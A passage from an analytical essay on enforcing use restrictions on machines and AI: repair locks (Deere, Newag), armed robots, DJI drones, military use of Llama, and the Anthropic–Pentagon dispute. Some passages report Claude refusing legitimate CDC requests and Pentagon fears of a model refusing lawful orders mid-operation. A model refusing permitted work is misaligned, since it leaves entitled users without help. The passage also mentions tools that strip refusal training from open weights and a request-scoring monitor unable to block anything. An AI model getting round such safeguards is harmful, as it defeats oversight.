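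A robot maker can avoid Lexmark's mistake by encrypting the firmware. It can avoid *Chamberlain* by suing in the Ninth Circuit, which refused to follow that decision in Blizzard's dispute over the Glider bot. The court held that circumvention can violate section 1201 even if it leads to no copyright infringement. A ban on arming a robot may therefore fail as a copyright condition but still get legal support if the owner has to break a firmware lock to arm it. An owner who attaches a gun with its own battery breaks no lock and so does not violate section 1201.

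### A lock on weights alone

Section 1201 protects locks only on works that copyright covers, and firmware easily qualifies. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover model weights. If they are right, a customer who breaks the encryption on a file that contains only weights does not seem to violate section 1201. *Static Control* supports this, because Lexmark could not base a section 1201 claim on a program that was probably not copyrightable.

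A developer could try to avoid the problem by encrypting the weights together with the program that runs them. The lock would then control access to a copyrighted program, which might be enough in California. But under *Chamberlain*, a customer could answer that taking the weights is unrelated to the rights in the program. A judge might also suspect that the developer had added a few pages of code just to get the protection. In *Static Control*, one judge warned against letting manufacturers use such small changes to create monopolies over goods.

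The developer could also argue that the lock protects other people's works. The wording of section 1201 does not require the locked work to belong to the person who sues, and anyone injured by a violation can bring a claim. If weights contain copies of songs and novels, a lock on the weights controls access to them. This argument fits the text quite well, but few developers would want to make it, because saying that weights contain copies would help the authors who are suing AI companies.

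Neither argument offers much protection for safeguards in published weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has access to the whole file. Training the model to refuse certain requests limits what it writes, so removing the refusals doesn't give anyone access to a locked work. A tool that removes them, such as Heretic, is therefore probably not a circumvention tool, even if using it on a Llama model breaks Meta's licence. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected an exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from sources other than section 1201, such as companies' terms of service.

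A developer that encrypts its weights for a known customer can still use contract and trade-secret law. Section 1201 would have been most useful against people who have no contract with the developer.

### Deere's repair software

John Deere's farm machines contain electronic controllers, and a mechanic who replaces one needs special software to pair it with the machine. In January 2025, Illinois, Minnesota and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, sued Deere. Three more states joined in February. The FTC alleged that Deere made the only tools that could do every electronic repair and supplied them only to its dealers, and that farmers therefore paid more and waited longer for repairs. The case rested on antitrust law, which can force a company to share its tools whether or not it is legal to break the company's locks.

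On July 8, 2026, Deere agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) requires Deere for ten years to offer owners and independent repairers resources equivalent to those its dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms. These include the ability to disable electronic locks and immobilisers for a repair, to replace and reprogram controllers, and to restart a machine after an emissions fault shuts it down. Deere must also supply new tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them.

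By December 31, 2026, Deere must let people reprogram machines offline. If a repair tool always had to contact Deere's server, Deere could refuse a repair. The order needed the judge's signature to become legally binding, but Deere promised to comply in the meantime. The order covers only farm equipment, and the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* reports that a separate case over Deere's construction and forestry machines was continuing.

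Deere had offered repair tools before, under voluntary agreements with little or no means of enforcement. According to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, those tools were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than the ones dealers had. Under the new order, Deere has to file regular reports, officials can inspect its records on five days' notice, and a court can punish violations as contempt.

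Farmers had brought their own class action. In April 2026, Deere agreed to settle it for $99 million, again with no finding of wrongdoing (Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026)). Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the class should include more than 200,000 buyers of repair services, so the fund averages less than $500 each before legal fees. A news report quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026) puts the recovery at 26% to 53% of the alleged overcharges, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical case.

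Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, objected that the compensation was not enough. The judge gave preliminary approval, set December 4, 2026 as the deadline for objections, and scheduled a final hearing for January 19, 2027. The farmers and Deere have agreed that both settlements cover the same repair resources.

Few farmers seem to use the new tools so far. Wired, also quoted by Tsai, reported in September 2026 that Deere's Pro Service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, and that many customers did not know about it. Some farmers may prefer a dealer, but a right to repair will do little against a monopoly if few owners exercise it.

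### Newag's trains

In 2022 the Polish rail workshop SPS could not work out why trains it had serviced would not start. Newag, the manufacturer, said SPS had broken something. Then two more trains that were still waiting to go to SPS developed the same fault. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software.

The researchers found code that seemed designed to stop trains serviced by Newag's rivals. According to iFixit, the first version locked a train that had stood still for ten days. After Newag had repaired the two waiting trains, the researchers found that the limit on those trains had risen to 21 days. Another version used GPS to check whether a train was near a known workshop. One batch of trains also shut down when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers.

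Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes a train that locked itself on November 21 and December 21 each year and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop was due to service the train in November 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

Newag denies adding the locks and has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. But Newag would have gained from the locks. One of the researchers told iFixit that Newag had charged about €25,000 each time it unlocked a train, and iFixit estimates that the market for servicing these trains is worth around $40 million a year. Newag has not convincingly explained how the code got into trains owned by several different operators.

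Newag sued SPS and the researchers. It demanded about 6.5 million złoty ($1.7 million) in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5.1 million złoty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of its personal rights. The Warsaw hearings began on August 28, 2024, and the judge refused to hold them in private. Neither case is known to have reached a final judgment.

The copyright claim depends on what counts as a repair. In *Top System* (C-13/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that the lawful purchaser of a program needs no licence to decompile it (translate it back into readable code) in order to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no error, because they unlocked the trains by changing a stored value without changing the program. On this view, they didn't need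 to decompile it.

This argument is weak, because the researchers had to understand the program to know which value to change. It also contradicts Newag's suggestion that hackers had installed the locks. Still, the researchers face years of litigation even if they win, and other engineers may decide that examining a locked machine isn't worth the risk.

One operator avoided the legal question by disconnecting the GPS receiver, according to iFixit.

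### Laws that limit locks

Some American states now restrict parts pairing, in which a manufacturer programs a machine to accept only replacement parts it has approved. Oregon passed the first such ban in 2024, and it applies to products sold from 2025. The law bars manufacturers from using pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, make the device perform worse, or show misleading warnings about the part. Colorado passed a similar ban later in 2024, which took effect in January 2026. An earlier Colorado law required makers of farm equipment to supply tools and software for repair.

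The EU's repair directive has applied since July 31, 2026. Manufacturers of listed products must repair them at a consumer's request. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property.

None of these laws was written with robots mainly in mind, and their coverage differs considerably.

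| Law | Household robot | Industrial robot | Harvesting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's pairing ban | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado's laws | Probably covered | Probably covered, unless an exclusion applies | Probably covered by the farm law |
| EU repair directive | Not on the original list | Not covered | Not covered |

The directive's list includes vacuum cleaners, but the definition comes from an older rule that excludes robot vacuums. This part of the directive would therefore not help the owner of a vacuum like Harishankar's iLife, which stopped working after he blocked its data.

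The exceptions for safety and security also vary. Colorado lets manufacturers release tools for electronic security locks through secure systems that verify the requester's identity. Its farm equipment law does not let owners change settings in ways that break safety or emissions laws. Oregon's ban on parts pairing has no broad safety exception, and Apple opposed it for that reason, arguing that phones would have to accept parts of unknown origin. In Europe a manufacturer can probably cite safety as a legitimate reason, and courts will have to decide how much proof the manufacturer needs.

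Even the broadest of these laws might not affect a lock that blocks weapons. A ban on parts pairing protects the use of replacement parts, such as a new battery or leg motor. A gun mount isn't a replacement part, so a robot maker could probably still block its robots from powering one.

### Safety or monopoly

Manufacturers have a serious argument for closed firmware. A robot arm that works beside people depends on software limits to its speed and force, and an owner in a hurry may be tempted to raise them, putting bystanders at risk without their agreement. Newag writes in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) that any unauthorised interference with a train's control system seriously endangers passengers. Manufacturers also worry that thieves will use repair tools to disable immobilisers. The soldiers who stole tractors from Melitopol might have got them working if such tools had been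 freely available.

Repair advocates answer that companies use safety as an excuse to charge more. The Newag case supports this, since the locks were triggered by time spent idle and by the location of workshops, neither of which indicates a dangerous repair. The researchers were also more careful than Newag's account suggests. Woźniak explains that changing the software would have required a new safety certificate before the trains could legally run, so they altered only stored values and left one train unfixed because repairing it would have meant changing its program. Safety law therefore protected passengers without giving Newag control over repairs.

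The available evidence on ordinary repairs mostly supports the advocates. In a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of their repair restrictions. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration found too little evidence to conclude that outside companies' servicing of medical devices was causing a widespread safety problem. The Deere case is weaker evidence because it ended before a trial could test the allegations.

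Poor data partly explains these findings, since few accident reports record who last repaired a machine. The findings also concern repairs, where people were trying to make a product work as designed. They are weak evidence about owners who deliberately remove a limit, for example to arm a robot.

A law based on that difference could protect a weapons ban without protecting a repair monopoly. Deere's order nearly draws the same line. It defines necessary repair tools as those needed to return a machine to full working condition "in accordance with factory specifications". It requires Deere to let people reinstall embedded software, but does not clearly require it to accept software that owners write. Under a similar order, a robot maker would have to help a customer replace a broken controller, but could still design the new one so that it won't work with a weapon. The order also lets Deere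 check that a user is authorised to work on a particular machine, which makes the tools less useful to thieves.

Attachments are harder to deal with than repairs. A lock that lets a robot power only approved attachments blocks a competitor's cheaper camera as well as a rifle, so the manufacturer can defend a profitable restriction by citing the risk of weapons. A law could require the manufacturer to approve any attachment that meets published safety standards, and let an independent body decide disputes. This would cost money, and someone could still modify an approved gripper to pull a trigger.

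Legislators could instead forbid the harmful act. Boston Dynamics supported a Massachusetts bill, introduced in 2023, to ban the sale and use of robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions that include the military. If such a law existed, Congress could limit section 1201 to people who break a lock to infringe copyright or commit another unlawful act. A farmer could then buy a repair tool from anyone, while someone who unlocked a robot to arm it would violate both laws. The manufacturer could no longer decide alone which uses deserve legal protection, and it could enforce its commercial restrictions only as ordinary contract terms.

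The EU has taken another approach to dangerous modifications. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires machines to keep evidence of changes to safety software. It also generally gives a business that makes a substantial modification affecting safety the same legal duties as a manufacturer. A workshop can therefore alter a robot, but it is legally responsible for the result. This should work well against a company with a reputation and insurance, but much less well against someone who wants an armed robot and does not expect an inspection.

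## Armies and governments as users

Safety inspectors and lawsuits by private companies are unlikely to deter an army that wants an armed robot. On October 6, 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter to discourage such robots. The six robot makers pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that makes them mobile, and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. The letter created no inspector or penalty to enforce these promises, and it did not object to weapons that governments already use for defence and policing.

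### Armed robots

In February 2021 MSCHF, a New York art collective, mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot it had bought from Boston Dynamics and invited the public to take turns steering it around a mock gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the plan, saying it opposed any portrayal of its technology that promotes "violence, harm, or intimidation". According to MSCHF, the company also offered the group two more robots for free if it took the gun off. The event went ahead on February 24.

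Boston Dynamics could easily detect this breach because MSCHF advertised it in advance. The company also knew who was responsible and could have sued them in an American court. But a lawsuit over a paintball gun would have given the artists more of the attention they wanted, and Boston Dynamics had lost little that a court could measure. It responded publicly with a statement and an attempt to bargain.

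Robots that look like Unitree's have appeared with real weapons. In August 2022, two months before the pledge, a Russian company showed a robot dog carrying an anti-tank rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. Observers thought the machine under the black cover was a Unitree Go1. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. That robot also resembled a Unitree model, and the company denied selling robots to the Chinese military. The denial may be true even if the robot was Unitree's, because an army can buy one through a dealer or a university.

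In 2024 the Ohio company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420. The robot looked like one of Unitree's. Throwflame was a more promising target for enforcement than an army because it had a registered name and a public price list. But if Throwflame bought its robots from a dealer, a Unitree lawsuit would have faced the same problems as Lexmark's lawsuit over refilled toner cartridges. Unitree could still have told its dealers to stop supplying Throwflame. There is no public sign that it did so, sued anyone or disabled an armed robot.

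The pledge has probably kept the six companies from developing weapons themselves, which matters because a manufacturer can integrate a gun much better than a hobbyist can. It has done less to keep armed robots out of armies. An army that cannot buy an armed robot from Boston Dynamics can turn to Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that did not sign and had shown its robot dog with a rifle at a US Army trade show in October 2021. In May 2025, members of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked US agencies to investigate Unitree's links to the Chinese military, even though the company had signed the pledge.

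### DJI's drones at the front

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, has tried to restrict military use through its dealers. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said that its distributors and resellers had agreed not to sell drones to customers who clearly planned to use them for military purposes, and not to help modify drones for such purposes. DJI said it would end its relationship with any dealer that broke this commitment. On April 26 it also suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesman told Reuters that the company wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat.

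Both armies nevertheless kept using DJI drones in large numbers. Volunteers bought them in ordinary shops across Europe and drove them to Ukraine, while Russian buyers obtained them through other countries. A shop assistant selling one drone cannot tell whether the buyer will film a wedding or give it to a brigade. The dealers' promise covered only customers who "clearly" planned a military use, so a dealer could keep the promise and still supply both sides. DJI could have asked dealers to limit how many drones each customer bought, but a volunteer could have evaded the limit by sending friends to buy more.

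DJI could not easily use the drones' software to block one army without the other either. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked the company to block Russian users. DJI replied that it could not switch off particular drones, and that a no-fly zone over Ukraine would affect every DJI drone there, including Ukrainian ones. SpaceX could later use a whitelist for Starlink because the terminals need its network, but a DJI drone flies without contacting DJI.

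Soldiers also removed the limits that DJI, the manufacturer, had built into its drones. A group of Russian programmers distributed replacement firmware called 1001, which removed height limits and no-fly zones and made it harder for an enemy to locate the pilot. Volunteers could install it on a new drone before sending it to the front. In July 2025 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that unknown hackers had disrupted the servers the group used to distribute the firmware. The attack delayed new installations, but drones that already had the firmware could presumably keep flying. DJI itself apparently had no way to interfere like this.

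DJI itself then removed one of its main US restrictions. Until January 2025, it blocked its drones from taking off in certain restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. On January 13, the company announced that American pilots would instead see a warning they could dismiss. DJI argued that pilots are responsible for their flights and that US rules now require most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which helps the authorities find offenders. American law had never required the automatic block.

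This argument is reasonable for pilots who fear a fine, but much weaker for someone who wants to attack an airport and doesn't expect to keep the drone. The change also came at an awkward time, four days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Brendan Schulman, who had once run DJI's policy work, called the change a remarkable shift in the company's approach to safety. It also shows that a technical restriction can end without anyone breaking it. The manufacturer has to maintain the restriction and deal with annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so it may remove a restriction that still works.

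### Llama in two armies

Open weights are even easier to obtain than drones. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Their paper had six authors from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this.

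The training data included 100,000 military dialogues, a small number for a language model, and the paper did not establish that any soldier had used ChatBIT. The case is good evidence that military researchers ignored Meta's terms, but weak evidence that Llama gave the Chinese army a useful capability. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the army was "unauthorized" and contrary to its acceptable-use policy. It also said the role of a single outdated model was irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI.

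Meta knew what the breach was and who had committed it because the researchers had published their names, so the detection and identification parts of the deterrence formula had both succeeded. But the chance of reaching the violator was still close to zero, because no court was likely to make the Chinese army delete a model. Ending the licence would not have removed or disabled the model on the researchers' computers.

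Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Booz Allen. Llama's policy still forbade military use, so Meta was making an exception. It soon extended the exception to close US allies such as Britain and Australia.

Meta was entitled to favour some armies over others, and it argued that American open models should support American security. Lockheed Martin's lawyers check licence terms, so the ban had probably restrained it and similar contractors. Once Meta exempted them, the ban applied mainly to armies that had no reason to obey it. The ban still let Meta say that it had not approved the Chinese project, which may have been useful in Washington.

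### Three obstacles

Enforcement against armies fails for three reasons, and each leaves the developer with different options.

| Obstacle | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state is beyond the reach of the courts | Chinese military researchers use Llama | Keep the weights private, or make the product depend on a service that it can refuse |
| A buyer resells or gives away the product | Volunteers take DJI drones to the front | Supply fewer dealers, trace serial numbers, and lock each machine separately |
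| The developer's own government rejects the terms | The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses" of Claude | Refuse to sell, and ask a court to limit any punishment |

Foreign armies often buy through resellers, so a developer may face two of these obstacles at once. Better tracking of resale can slow an army's purchases and make them more expensive, but it cannot force the army to answer a lawsuit.

A domestic government is an unusual user because courts can reach it and it normally keeps its contracts. It also has less need to break a restriction, because it can insist on a contract without one. If the developer refuses, the government can buy elsewhere, and may be able to use powers that no private customer has. In a dispute with its own government, a developer therefore has to consider what it will lose by insisting on the terms, as well as the violator's losses from a breach, which the formula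 for deterrence already includes.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened to Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

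Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026, for example, they allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these prohibitions were in force.

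Anthropic and the Pentagon began to disagree in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much could be learned about Americans by using AI to analyze large amounts of data. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

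The disagreement was partly about who decides in a doubtful case. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael described this as an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond its usage policy. But an officer could reasonably object to having to phone a supplier during an operation, even if the supplier usually agreed.

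On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from military procurement. He also said the Defense Production Act might let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

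Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, before Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

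### A model without a kill switch

Michael warned in a four-page memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied in its April filing to the appeals court in Washington that it had no kill switch. Axios reports that the company also pointed to the Pentagon's opportunity to test each model before using it.

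The California court's order explains why the Pentagon's copy was so far beyond Anthropic's control. Once Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the weights stay the same. Anthropic cannot send a small update, as a software company might, and has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns a risk score to each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

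The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. This helped Anthropic's lawsuit, but without such access the company could not enforce its own terms. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or an official report.

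Anthropic has influence before deployment because it decides how to train each model. Government users had already encountered this influence in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no evidence that the refusals were malicious. The incident shows that a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct a legitimate government user, but not that Anthropic could have turned Claude off in the middle of an operation.

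At a hearing on May 19, the appeals judges in Washington focused on future models. Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI would be "totally different" three months later, so it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

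### Two laws, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 (military procurement) | Supply-chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | Not limited to adversaries, according to the appeals court |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
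| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as increasing the risk. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. The court permanently blocked the government's measures and cancelled the designation, as Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk*.

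Judge Lin's ruling limited how the government could punish a company for insisting on a use restriction, but it did not enforce the restriction. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that it was undisputedly free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in case No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The main question was whether a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully. The majority also read "deny" as declining to allow something. On this reading, a developer that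 trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model so as to deny a function.

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court found a risk despite the missing kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems that are "trapped in amber". Control over the next model was therefore enough to create a risk, even if Anthropic had no control over the current one.

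The majority also drew support from Claude's record. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports in the case file linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and according to Lin's order, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

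Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon should have tried something less drastic, as the 2018 act requires when a reasonable alternative is available. The majority replied that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. It also decided that the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice did not matter. Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded to them, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The court thought an earlier hearing would not have helped, since the company had already made its arguments and lost.

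Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage on free speech, in which the majority disagreed with Lin about what had caused the punishment. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon continued to negotiate. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The majority concluded that the dispute was about a contract, and that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue that contract.

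This timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal triggered the designation. It is weaker evidence that the company's public criticism played no part, because both became public at about the same time and Michael complained about both in his memorandum. The majority may still be right that the Pentagon would have excluded a company that refused quietly.

Henderson concluded in her dissent that the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of free speech. She read "manipulate" together with the words before it in the list, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and took the law to cover intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic, however, had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow. She wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

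She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. This is a serious objection to the majority's reading, because almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training alone counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate nearly any AI company it disagreed with, although it would still have to claim that national security made the exclusion necessary.

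The Pentagon's concern has some basis, however, because a model that refuses a lawful order in combat could lead to deaths. According to Reuters' account of the ruling, the majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during important operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

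Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would not have had to accept that uncertainty. It could have ended the contract, as Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do, and bought another model. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In practice, the judges disagreed about whether the government could use a security law for this when ordinary procurement rules already let it choose its suppliers.

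The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. But one designation is enough to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work, so its victory in San Francisco did not restore that business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.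 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the designation remained in force.

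### What Anthropic's terms achieved

Anthropic's two restrictions were part of the Pentagon's terms for about a year. Nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether military users obeyed them. But the Pentagon spent months trying to remove them, which suggests that it expected them to matter, since it would have had less reason to negotiate over restrictions it planned to ignore. Officials may also have objected on principle to a company setting limits on the military, even if they had no plans to cross those limits. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations fits either explanation.

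The restrictions also made a private negotiation public. Two courts and many newspapers examined whether the US military should use AI for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. They probably would not have done so if Anthropic had accepted the new language in January. The company also avoided agreeing to supply Claude for purposes it considered unsafe.

There is no evidence that the restrictions prevented either use by the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the deadline, so the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. Amodei called the agreement's reported safety measures "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor just after losing a customer, so his description is not strong evidence about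 how the measures work.

In response to Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contracts and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began to drop Claude within days of Trump's order, although Lin later blocked that wider ban. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it gave that figure in a lawsuit in which a large loss helped its case. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances.

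A large company may be able to absorb such a loss, but a start-up whose main customer is the military probably could not. Some customers may also trust the large company more for having kept its word. If the September ruling survives, small suppliers will have a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses" from the start, and only Congress and the courts will then set limits on military AI.
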